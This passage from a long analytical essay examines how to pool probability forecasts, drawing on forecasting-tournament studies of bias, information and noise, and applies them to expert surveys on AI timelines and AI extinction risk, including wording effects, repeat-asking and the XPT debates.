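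The model also predicts that extremizing will help superforecasters little, because they know a lot and share what they know in teams. Knowledge alone would not be enough. If two people each use 80% of the evidence and overlap as little as possible, the model moves an average forecast of 70% up to 82%. If they share 95% of what they use, it moves the average only to 71%, because each forecast already reflects nearly everything the other person knows. Satopää and colleagues note that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, whereas extremizing generally helped with the tournament's other forecasters.

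In their 2015 follow-up, Satopää and colleagues found much larger gaps. They estimated each person's share of the evidence and each pair's overlap, rather than assuming that these were equal for all people and all pairs. They based the estimates on how forecasts varied together across events, again without using outcomes. They then compared pools of forecasts from the 100 most active forecasters of the second year, a mix of superforecasters, ordinary team members and people working alone, in three periods before the expected resolution date.

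| Days before expected resolution | Events | Missing forecasts | Reduction in error compared with average log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–120 | 49 | 51% | 2% |
| 60–90 | 56 | 46% | 17% |
| 30–60 | 60 | 42% | 21% |

The error here is the square root of the Brier score, so a 21% reduction means a Brier score about 38% lower. Of the four noise-based pools, average log odds performed best and the mean performed worst. Satopää and colleagues also drew random groups of 5 to 65 forecasters, with a thousand draws for each size. The averages stopped improving at about 30 people, while the information-diversity pool was still improving at 65.

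These margins do not isolate the effect of information diversity, however, because the pool gives more weight to people who seem better informed, while every average in the comparison weights everyone equally. Satopää and colleagues left out weighted averages because they saw no clear way to set the weights from forecasts alone. Part of the pool's advantage may therefore come from giving skilled forecasters more weight, whatever the cause of the disagreement. The same method also beat the mean and the median in groups of more than ten when the students guessed people's body weights from identical photographs.

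The model has no term for noise either, so it counts anyone whose forecasts vary widely from event to event as well informed. Wide variation was a reasonable guide to how well informed people were in this tournament. Without using anyone's track record, the model put the average superforecaster's share of the evidence at 0.80, compared with 0.50 for members of ordinary teams and 0.47 for people working alone. In a group that nobody has screened for skill, wide variation could just as easily be due to carelessness.

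### Estimating noise and information together

A fairer test needs a model in which a forecaster can be both informed and noisy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built one, the BIN model, in *Bias, Information, Noise*. They explain its three parts with an example in which forecasters estimate the chance that two flips of a fair coin will both land heads. Before the first flip, that chance is 25%.

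- **Information:** A forecaster who learns the first result says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. This variation tracks the outcome.
- **Noise:** Another forecaster hears about an unrelated flip and mistakes it for the first one. That person also says 50% half the time and 0% half the time, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome.
- **Bias:** A third sees no flips but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so says 36% in every round.

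The informed forecaster and the noisy one give the same answers equally often, so telling them apart requires comparing their answers with the outcomes over many rounds. The BIN model makes this comparison for real events, on the probit scale. Bias is how far a group's reading of the evidence is too high or too low on average. Information is the part of the variation in those readings that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the rest. The model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

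Satopää and colleagues applied the model to tournament questions that had two possible outcomes and were open for at most 180 days. Each comparison used forecasts made 30 days before resolution on between 87 and 191 questions. The Good Judgment Project had randomly assigned some people to a tutorial on probability and some to teams whose members could debate one another's forecasts. Superforecasters were selected for their performance, so comparisons with them are not experiments. The table splits each gain in accuracy into three parts, as percentages of the comparison group's expected Brier score.

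| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters and ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters and untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

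Noise reduction accounts for more than 80% of the gain from training, about half of the gain from teamwork, and half of the superforecasters' advantage. The training tutorial warned people about biases such as ignoring base rates, yet it hardly changed their bias. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it taught people to translate vague hunches into numbers more consistently. Someone who has learned that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1 is less likely to use the two interchangeably.

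The model estimates noise at 1.02 and information at 0.32 for untrained individuals, on a scale where 1 is all the information there is. For superforecasters, it estimates noise at 0.28 and information at 0.60. Noise therefore accounted for most of the variation in untrained individuals' forecasts, but less than half of it in superforecasters'. When Satopää and colleagues removed noise or bias from the model, it predicted new data less well, but assuming that information was symmetric within each group made little difference. These results are some evidence against the claim that forecasters disagree mainly because they know different things.

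But the model treats any variation it can't link to outcomes as noise, so a poor fit can inflate the noise estimate. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They tested the model on simulated data and in a pilot experiment where people predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated game, and it correctly detected the noise, bias and information they had added. In the tournament data, though, the model's estimates imply a Brier score of about 0.245 for untrained individuals, who scored 0.19. The model gets the gap between them and the superforecasters about right but makes both groups look less accurate than they were.

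Noise in the BIN model can also be correlated across forecasters. If many forecasters believe the same misleading news story, and such stories mislead in different directions on different questions, the resulting errors count as noise, but averaging the forecasts on any one question would not remove them. A large noise estimate therefore supports the measurement-noise model only to the extent that forecasters' errors are independent.

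### What pooling does to noise and bias

Satopää and colleagues applied the BIN model to pooling rules in their 2022 study to measure how much noise pooling removes. Thirty days before resolution, taking the mean of untrained individuals' probabilities improved their expected Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 because the mean was too close to 50% and lost some information. Averaging probits avoided nearly all of this loss, so much of the noise in this tournament was noise that averaging can remove.

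The same study shows that extremizing can work for reasons unrelated to information diversity. Satopää and colleagues worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened only about 19% of the time. Untrained forecasters overestimated change; by the BIN estimates, their bias alone would raise an average forecast of 19% to about 33%. Extremizing moves forecasts away from 50%, so it pushes these back down. This improves the score here even if everyone has the same evidence, but it would worsen the score on questions where forecasters underestimate change.

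*Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* (Satopää, 2022) presents a method meant to allow for both noise and information diversity when there is only one question and no record of past accuracy. The method relies on a limit to how much well-informed people can disagree. Suppose two calibrated forecasters always say either 1% or 99%. Each is wrong about 1% of events, and whenever they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so they can disagree about at most 2% of events. If they disagree more often than that, at least one of them is noisy.

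The method starts from a baseline that the analyst supplies. It computes a pooled probability for each possible way of dividing the disagreement between noise and differences in information, and weights these probabilities by how well each division fits the forecasts. It usually extremizes when the group is large, but may move the pooled probability towards the baseline when there are fewer than about 20 people and a lot of noise.

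On the four years of tournament data, Satopää found that this method improved the Brier score by about 20% over simple averaging and by 10% to 25% over other common pools. Almost all of the gain came from better calibration. This is expected because the method mostly stretches the average, which hardly changes which events the group thinks are more likely.

The gain depended on who was forecasting. Satopää and colleagues found that averaging probits did better for groups made up almost entirely of teammates. Teammates had already shared their evidence, so their remaining disagreement was mostly noise, and the regularized method treated some of it as information. For superforecasters, no pool was significantly better than an average. This result makes the 0.005 lead in the 2014 demonstration, which also used superforecasters, look even less secure.

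### A fixed factor on Metaculus

Anyone who picks the extremizing factor after seeing the outcomes can make extremizing look good. Neyman and Roughgarden avoided this problem by deriving their factor of about 1.73 without using any forecasts. Sevilla included it in his test on 899 Metaculus questions. The pools below give more weight to recent forecasts. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

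| Pool | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, baseline 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Average log odds, best factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, baseline 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Average log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |

With a baseline of 50%, the theoretical factor did practically as well as the best factor Sevilla found in hindsight, so overfitting can't explain why the theoretical factor beat the plain averages. Under the simplest noise model, the average log odds should not need extremizing. The result therefore counts against noise as the only cause of disagreement, although it would also appear if forecasters were too cautious.

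The further gain from the 36% baseline is harder to interpret. Sevilla concedes that nobody would have known in advance that 36% of outcomes would be positive. Switching the baseline from 50% to 36% also raises every pooled forecast; an average of 50%, for example, becomes about 60%. The gain could therefore come from a better starting point for the evidence or from correcting forecasts that were generally too low.

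Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy more than extremizing did. It lowered the Brier score of the average log odds from 0.130 to 0.116, while extremizing from 50% lowered it from 0.116 to 0.111. Some of the disagreement on Metaculus evidently comes from old forecasts that people have not updated. Neither the measurement-noise model nor the information-diversity model treats out-of-date forecasts as a separate cause.

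Neyman, commenting on Sevilla's post, suspected that a fixed extremizing factor is not the best possible rule. When forecasts are close together, people probably share more of their information, so the pooler should extremize less. In Satopää's regularized method, very wide disagreement is a sign of noise, which is also a reason to extremize less. Together, these are reasons to extremize most when disagreement is moderate. Neyman also thought analysts should ultimately set the factor from data.

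### From tournaments to AI timelines

Most of the tournament questions resolved within months, whereas ESPAI respondents forecast HLMI decades ahead. In the 2015 follow-up, the advantage of the information-diversity pool fell from 21% at one to two months to 2% at three to four months. The earliest forecasts also covered fewer events and had more gaps, so distance in time may not explain the whole drop. The 2022 study also fits an effect of distance, because at the longer end of its 60-day range the regularized method gained more from reducing bias than from combining information. Satopää and colleagues suggest that forecasters are often about equally ignorant of the distant future; for example, few people in 2011 had special knowledge of how the Syrian civil war would end.

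If the same is true over decades, information diversity is a weaker reason to extremize AI timelines than to extremize tournament forecasts. It may still matter for the next few years, since a researcher who has worked with an unreleased model could know something that most respondents don't. For long-range questions, Satopää and colleagues recommend giving forecasters relevant base rates to reduce bias, then averaging the probits of their forecasts to reduce noise. An analyst can average the probits of the HLMI answers, but there is no agreed base rate for such an event.

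Tournament forecasters also knew they would be scored, and they could revise their forecasts as news came in. The ESPAI's respondents answer once, are not scored, and mostly have no practice. They resemble the tournament's untrained individuals more than its superforecasters, so their answers probably contain at least as much noise. That favors averaging, but averaging would not remove any shared bias. The tournament's outcomes showed that untrained people overestimated change, but no outcome yet shows whether AI researchers' HLMI forecasts are too early or too late.

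Regularized aggregation does not require known outcomes, so an analyst could apply it to the HLMI answers now, but would have to choose a baseline and assume that all respondents started from it. Estimating bias, information and noise separately would take many resolved questions. The BIN model also treats events as independent, which was reasonable for a tournament that asked about both bond yields and Arctic sea ice. Satopää and colleagues warn that macroeconomic events may depend much more heavily on one another because they share an underlying process. The same is probably true of AI milestones, since a single advance in training methods could bring dozens of them forward at once. Those outcomes would then provide little more evidence about the forecasters than a single outcome would.

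## How much experts' answers change with the wording or on a second asking

Researchers can look for noise in AI forecasts without waiting for outcomes. They can ask two randomly chosen groups the same question in different words. Random assignment gives both groups much the same mix of knowledge, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording. Researchers can also ask the same people the same question twice and compare their answers.

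### Asking for a date or for a probability

The 2023 ESPAI included a large wording experiment. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of two formats for all timing questions. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities format gave dates for set probabilities, and those in the fixed-years format gave probabilities for set dates.

Someone with a settled forecast who sees an even chance of HLMI within 20 years should say "20 years" when asked when the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. The two groups' answers did not match. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated, the median fixed-probabilities respondent put a 50% chance at 20 years. In the fixed-years group, the median probability was only 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until the 40-year horizon.

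The fitted curves have the same twofold gap. Grace and colleagues found that the average forecast reached 50% after 17 years (2040, counting from 2023) in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years (2057) in the fixed-years group. The well-known 2047 date comes from giving the two groups equal weight. If everyone had received the fixed-probabilities format, the survey's headline date would have been about 2040.

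For some milestones, the question format affects forecasts about as much as who is answering. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year for that same 50% chance, so a typical forecast from the first group would have been among the latest in the second.

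For HLMI, disagreement within each group is larger than the gap between the groups. Among people who gave a 50% date, the 15th percentile was 7 years and the 85th was 50 years, a sevenfold range. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and both groups are equally spread out, the question format accounts for about 12% of the total variance, and disagreement among people who read the same wording accounts for the other 88%.

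The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed another group of machine learning researchers in 2019 and found that the fixed-probabilities format shortened timelines by 57%. In a statistical model with only demographic variables, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with degrees from North America. When the model also included features of the survey, the format was the only significant predictor.

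No one has established why answers differ between the formats. One possibility is that asking when a milestone will become 90% likely implies that it eventually will. A skeptic has to reject that premise by writing "never", as some ESPAI respondents did. Grace and colleagues recorded such answers as 100 million years. In the fixed-years format, a skeptic can enter a low probability.

### Asking about tasks or occupations

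ESPAI also assigned people at random to questions about HLMI or FAOL. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could remain beyond them. The probability of FAOL by any date should therefore be about as high as that of HLMI. The respondents put it far lower, and the average forecasts reach 50% in 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw answers shows how the choice of milestone and the choice of format add up:

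| Milestone | Median number of years until a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 30% |
| FAOL | 70 | 2% |

The typical respondent put the probability of something close to full automation by 2043 at 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on the question. A pooling rule makes a much smaller difference. Squaring the odds, for example, would lower 30% to about 16%.

Grace and colleagues consider several explanations for the gap. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL dates might be later because respondents expected wars or other catastrophes. The gap is probably too large for this to be the main cause. The mean probability of arrival within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If respondents regarded the two milestones as the same event, the average respondent would have to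 think a major disruption to science within 20 years was at least 65% likely.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and health care. After thinking about the hardest cases, people may well give later dates for all occupations. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, even though they were instructed to consider only feasibility.

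All of these explanations imply that respondents' answers depended on what the question brought to mind, and none requires the two groups to have had different evidence about AI. The gap exceeded 60 years in the same direction in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, although the samples were largely different, so independent errors are unlikely to explain it.

Zhang and colleagues asked their new 2019 sample when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. The pooled date for a 50% chance was 2060. The same pooling method gave 2058 for the 2016 respondents, who had forecast HLMI, a harder milestone. The easier milestone should arrive sooner, so either forecasts had moved later since 2016 or the new respondents paid little attention to the definition. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" has a much larger effect, though it should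 hardly matter.

### Asking about extinction

The 2023 ESPAI gave each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power:

| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

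Respondents gave the event in the last row a higher probability than the event in the first. The last event cannot be more probable, because losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey had a similar difference. Naming a particular cause of disaster apparently makes the disaster seem more likely.

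This shift of about 3 percentage points is small compared with the standard deviation of answers to each question, which is 22 to 26 points. Some wording changes have no measurable effect. Grace and colleagues added an example about bias in AI models to their definition of AI safety research, and this made no significant difference to how much priority people thought such research should get.

The largest known effect comes from a survey of the public. As Grace and colleagues recount, the XPT's organizers asked college graduates about existential risks from AI in two ways. Those who saw example odds for other low-probability events gave estimates almost a million times lower, roughly the gap between 5% and one in 20 million. In log odds, that is about twice the distance from 50% to 0.1%.

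The unit of measurement may not explain all of this. The example odds also gave people points of comparison, and someone who has just read the odds of a rare accident may feel that extinction should be rarer still. Percentages can also inflate small probabilities, because a person who thinks an event is very unlikely tends to write 1%, which is 10,000 times too high if their considered answer would be one in a million.

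AI researchers may be less susceptible to this effect. Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and quantitative training could reduce it. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which they take as a sign that further examples would not radically lower these people's estimates. That evidence is indirect, and even a much weaker effect would matter. If example odds lowered researchers' estimates only a hundredfold, a 5% risk would become 0.05%. By comparison, doubling the log odds of a 5% forecast, with a baseline of 50%, lowers it less than twentyfold.

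The result also weakens the case for pooling small probabilities in log odds. The geometric mean of odds treats 1% and 0.01% as very different opinions, but if the same people would change their answers by a much larger factor after seeing a few examples, their exact answers contain little information.

### Why a large sample does not remove a wording effect

These experiments show that experts' answers contain error, but they do not directly support the measurement-noise model. That model needs independent errors, whereas a wording effect moves the average of everyone who reads the same words:

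answer = true value + effect of the wording + personal error.

Averaging many answers reduces the effect of individual errors but not the effect of the wording. About 850 people answered the HLMI question in each format. Given how widely their answers varied, independent errors would leave the typical forecast uncertain by about 3%, or roughly half a year on a forecast of 17 years. Surveying ten times as many people would reduce this uncertainty to about 1%, but the format would still change the forecast by a factor of two.

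Within each format, the effect of the wording is an error shared by all respondents. Using both formats helps only if their effects are equal and opposite. Grace and colleagues reasonably give the formats equal weight because they do not know which is more accurate, but that does not mean the truth lies halfway between the two results. One could treat the effect of wording as a random error that averages out, but the sample size would then be the number of wordings, which is two for HLMI, rather than the number of respondents.

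Adamczewski merges HLMI with FAOL, and also merges the two question formats, arguing that scientists routinely pool things that are similar in some ways and different in others. He points out that the published results have always merged the formats, so anyone who objects to merging the milestones should, for consistency, object to that too. His merged curve doesn't rely on a single wording, but it still depends on which wordings the survey included and how much weight each one gets. So does the wide spread of answers in his charts. He acknowledges that some of this spread comes from sensitivity to the questions, and that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

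Wording affects comparisons between surveys less than it affects the dates themselves, because an effect that stays constant cancels when we subtract one survey's result from another's. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same two formats. The fixed-years format tends to give later dates, yet in 2023 it put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. The direction of the change between the surveys is therefore more reliable than the date from either one.

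The wording experiments give the measurement-noise model some indirect support. If experts already had a worked-out forecast, their answers would be consistent across formats. The large format effects suggest that many work out an answer on the spot. Such answers probably also depend on chance influences that vary by person, such as which recent news comes to mind, and the resulting errors would tend to cancel when forecasts are pooled. ESPAI cannot measure these errors by comparing formats, because each respondent saw only one. Nobody knows whether the format changed everyone's answers moderately or some people's answers a lot.

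Some independent mistakes are visible in the data. The probability that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later, but 196 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 gave at least one set of answers in which it fell. Others entered a calendar year where the question asked for a number of years. In Zhang and colleagues' new sample, 12 of the 310 people who answered the forecasting questions gave probabilities in an impossible order. The analysts removed or corrected these answers. Equally careless answers that happened to be in a possible order remain in the data, so the known cases are only a minimum.

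### What a second asking can show

To measure independent error, researchers need repeated answers from the same people. The usual statistic is the test–retest correlation, which is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another and 0 if their first answers do not help to predict their second. Suppose each answer is the sum of a stable view and a momentary error, and that the errors on the two occasions are unrelated. Then

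test–retest correlation = variance of stable views / (variance of stable views + variance of momentary errors).

If the correlation between first and second answers is 0.7, momentary errors make up 30% of the variance in answers. The other 70% comes from everything that stays the same, including private information but also differences in prior beliefs, in how people interpret the question and in how they use the probability scale. Someone who always exaggerates will do so both times, so asking again cannot detect this error, though it may cancel out across people. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. A retest after a week or two therefore gives a lower limit on the share of noise.

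With a longer gap between askings, people forget their first answers, but they also learn things. News that moves everyone's forecast by the same amount does not affect the correlation between the two sets of answers, because people keep their relative positions. News that moves some people more than others lowers it, just as noise does. Suppose stable views have a variance of 3 and momentary errors a variance of 1. An immediate retest gives a correlation of 0.75, which correctly puts the noise share at 25%. If people then update in different ways over the following year, adding a variance of 1 that is unrelated to their earlier views, the correlation falls to 0.67. An analyst who ignored the updates would put the noise share at 33%.

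Asking a third time can help to separate momentary errors from real changes of mind. Momentary errors lower the correlation between any two rounds by the same amount, however far apart the rounds are, whereas real changes of mind accumulate and lower it more between distant rounds. Under fairly simple assumptions, the share of the variance that is free of momentary error equals the product of the two correlations between adjacent rounds, divided by the correlation between the first and third rounds. If adjacent rounds correlate at 0.6 and the first and third at 0.5, that share is 0.72, so momentary errors account for 28% of the variance. An estimate from two rounds alone would put them at 40%.

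### Researchers asked again after three years

Zhang and colleagues believed their 2019 survey was the first to re-contact the same people about AI timelines. They wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 ESPAI and received 84 replies. After exclusions, they could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. These people saw the same HLMI definition and format as in 2016, so the wording should not have caused any change in their answers.

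Between 2016 and 2019, the panel's pooled 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57. The change was not statistically significant, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the panel's small size. With only 49 people, the test could have missed a real shift of a decade, so the result does not show whether the panel's opinion changed.

It is also hard to identify news that would explain a delay. Over the same three years, survey forecasts for several nearer milestones moved earlier. The 50% date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively link to advances in language models. Mostly different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison is rough. Still, if the panel's change was real, these researchers came to expect human-level AI later while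 their field came to expect many of the steps towards it sooner.

The 49 may not be typical of the original sample. Of those who replied, 14% had undergraduate degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not. Researchers with these degrees tend to expect HLMI earlier, which may help explain why in 2016 the panel's forecast was 2062, while the full sample's was 2058.

The main limitation of using 2062 and 2076 to study noise is that they are group dates. A pooled date can stay the same while members swap earlier and later forecasts, and it can shift by 14 years while the members stay in the same order. ESPAI's questions about an intelligence explosion illustrate how little we can infer about individuals from stable group results. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an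 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years. The medians would be this stable whether everyone had firm but differing opinions or answered at random from the same wide range.

### LEAP's repeated question

LEAP has more recent data from a larger panel. Its first survey, in summer 2025, asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is an epochal event comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among levels 5 to 10, and their expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

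LEAP repeated the question nine months later. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Of these, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that.

Those figures seem to indicate stable opinions, but one point is a long way on this scale. Panelists could choose from only six levels, and the average expected levels were between 7.5 and 8.1. If most people's forecasts lie close together, many will stay within a point of their first answer even if the two answers have nothing to do with each other. The correlation implied by the 74% therefore depends on how widely the panelists differed to begin with. If changes follow a bell curve and the spread is the same in both rounds, the implied values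 are roughly these:

| Standard deviation of panelists' expected levels | Test–retest correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 |

The 74% is thus compatible with anything from pure noise to fairly stable opinions. The correlation is simple to calculate from the individual forecasts and could show where in that range the opinions fall.

The direction of the changes is more informative. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Independent errors mostly cancel in such averages, so the rises probably reflect a real response to nine months of AI progress. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which halved the gap between the groups without any organized debate. However, about 30 of the 264 panelists lowered their expected level by more than a full level. Some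 may have interpreted the news differently or followed different news. Others probably had no firm view of where AI belonged on the scale and would have given a different answer even a week later.

Experts also disagree because they interpret questions differently. Asking them again would mostly miss this, since each can keep the same interpretation and repeat the same answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the project's 2025 working paper, describes several cases in its early surveys. One question asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. For 2040, a quarter of experts said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more. Their written explanations showed that they disagreed partly about what the question meant. Those with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful contribution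 from AI, while those with low forecasts tended to require more. Some of the low forecasters also pointed to the prize's rules, under which at least two years must pass between publication and an award.

In another case, LEAP dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. A third question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of the state of AI. The average answer was 23%. One panelist might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance of rapid progress and expect nearly everyone to agree if it happens. Another might be certain that progress will be slower but expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid progress" anyway.

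LEAP should eventually provide better evidence. It plans to repeat its recurring questions once a year, and a third round would let analysts separate noise from changes of mind. The project has already tested whether default values on the forecasting screen and the order of the options affect answers, but the working paper defers the results to a later report. The project also plans experiments with wording.

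### Uncertainty within forecasters and disagreement between them

The LEAP working paper attributes 49% of the total variation in expert forecasts to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. It would be wrong to read the 49% as noise or the 51% as information.

The split applies to questions about quantities, such as the share of US work hours that people will do with help from generative AI in 2030. Each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value half the time. LEAP fits a curve to these answers and combines everyone's curves into one wide distribution. It then divides the variance of that distribution using a standard formula:

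total variance = average variance of the individual curves + variance of the individual averages.

For work hours, the typical expert's own uncertainty is about as wide as the disagreement among experts. The typical expert's range runs from 9% to 28%, and the middle half of the experts' medians runs from 9% to 30%.

The within-forecaster part of the variance is the uncertainty that people express about the world. An expert who gives a range of 9% to 28% today and the same range next week is uncertain, but their answer has no momentary noise. The between-forecaster part contains every source of disagreement. If one expert's average is 20%, another's is 40%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points, both parts of the variance are 100. This is true whether the two experts studied different evidence or picked their numbers at random from the same list. A shared error does not show up in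 either part, because it moves both experts together.

The comparison between the two parts does permit one useful check. For any set of guesses, the following is always true:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their average + variance between them.

If people's stated ranges are the right width, their average squared error over many questions will equal the within-forecaster variance. The between-forecaster variance therefore can't exceed the within-forecaster variance in the long run, and equals it only if the group's average is exactly right every time. In the example, the experts answer 20% and 40%, and both expect to miss by about 10 points. If the truth is 30%, both miss by 10 points and their average squared error is 100. If the truth is 40%, one misses by 20 points and the other is exactly right, so their average squared error is 200.

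A between-forecaster share above 50% is a sign of overconfidence. The share is 51% for the LEAP experts and 63% for the public. If experts disagreed only because they had different evidence, and each allowed properly for the evidence they lacked, their share would be below 50%, since nobody expects the average forecast to be perfect. Some of their disagreement therefore probably comes from noise, bias or differences in prior beliefs that their stated ranges do not cover.

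For the experts, though, this evidence is weak. The limit applies over many unrelated questions, while LEAP's early surveys had a modest number of related ones. Individual questions fall on both sides of the limit, with disagreement accounting for 59% of the variance in forecasts of AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales in 2027 and 35% for work hours in 2025. LEAP also infers the tails of each person's curve from the middle half, and if experts' true tails are fatter than the fitted ones, the within-forecaster share is too low. A small correction would bring the experts back under the limit, while the public's 63% would need a much larger one.

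## Whether forecasters agree once they have shared their arguments

A debate can help show whether two experts disagree because they know different things or because they started from different beliefs, which repeating or rewording a question cannot do. Experts who know different things can tell each other what they know. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked forecasters who disagreed about AI risk to debate, first in the XPT and then with a smaller group.

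### What sharing evidence should do

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two people with a common prior who have seen different evidence must still give an event the same probability if their probabilities are common knowledge. A common prior means that they would give the same probabilities to everything if neither had seen any evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on. They do not have to explain their evidence to each other. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how two such people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities, with each revising after hearing the other. They agree after finitely many rounds if there are only finitely many things either could have observed.

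Suppose two forecasters each see a separate flip of a coin drawn from the basket with one fair and one two-headed coin, and each gives a probability that it is two-headed. If one sees heads and says 2/3 while the other sees tails and says 0, the first can infer the tail from the 0 and drops to 0 as well. If both see heads, each can infer from the other's 2/3 that the other saw heads, and both move to 4/5.

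Under the information-diversity model, discussion should produce agreement, possibly on a probability more extreme than anyone gave at the start. Under the measurement-noise model, discussion should also narrow the range, but towards the middle, because people who know that their answers contain random error should move towards the group's average. Working in teams reduced noise in the IARPA tournament.

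Neither model has room for people who share all their evidence, reason carefully and still disagree. Differing priors can produce exactly that. By Bayes' rule,

log odds after the evidence = log odds before + log of the likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it is not. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 10%, and both learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3. They move to 0.3% and 25%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 111, as they did before, and the gap in percentage points has grown from about 10 to about 25.

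A common prior in Aumann's sense also requires agreement about what evidence means. Two people who both start at 5% do not have a common prior if one would find a decade of smooth AI progress reassuring and the other would find it uninformative.

### Four months of argument in the XPT

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. These counts come from a post by Williams. An earlier post in the same series, which Hadshar wrote with the institute about the AI results, swaps the two numbers. That must be a mistake, because Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialized in AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks or on existential risk in general.

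Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, debated the questions and wrote a joint document with the best arguments for the team's median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The organizers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning. Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the organizers also used reciprocal scoring, which scores participants on how closely they predict the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters.

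These were the median forecasts on AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The project's first full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023),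 describes the convergence as minimal and the disagreement about AI as the largest in the tournament.

Independent noise cannot explain an eightfold gap between group medians, because it would mostly cancel among 88 superforecasters and 29 experts. The cause must be something members of the same group share.

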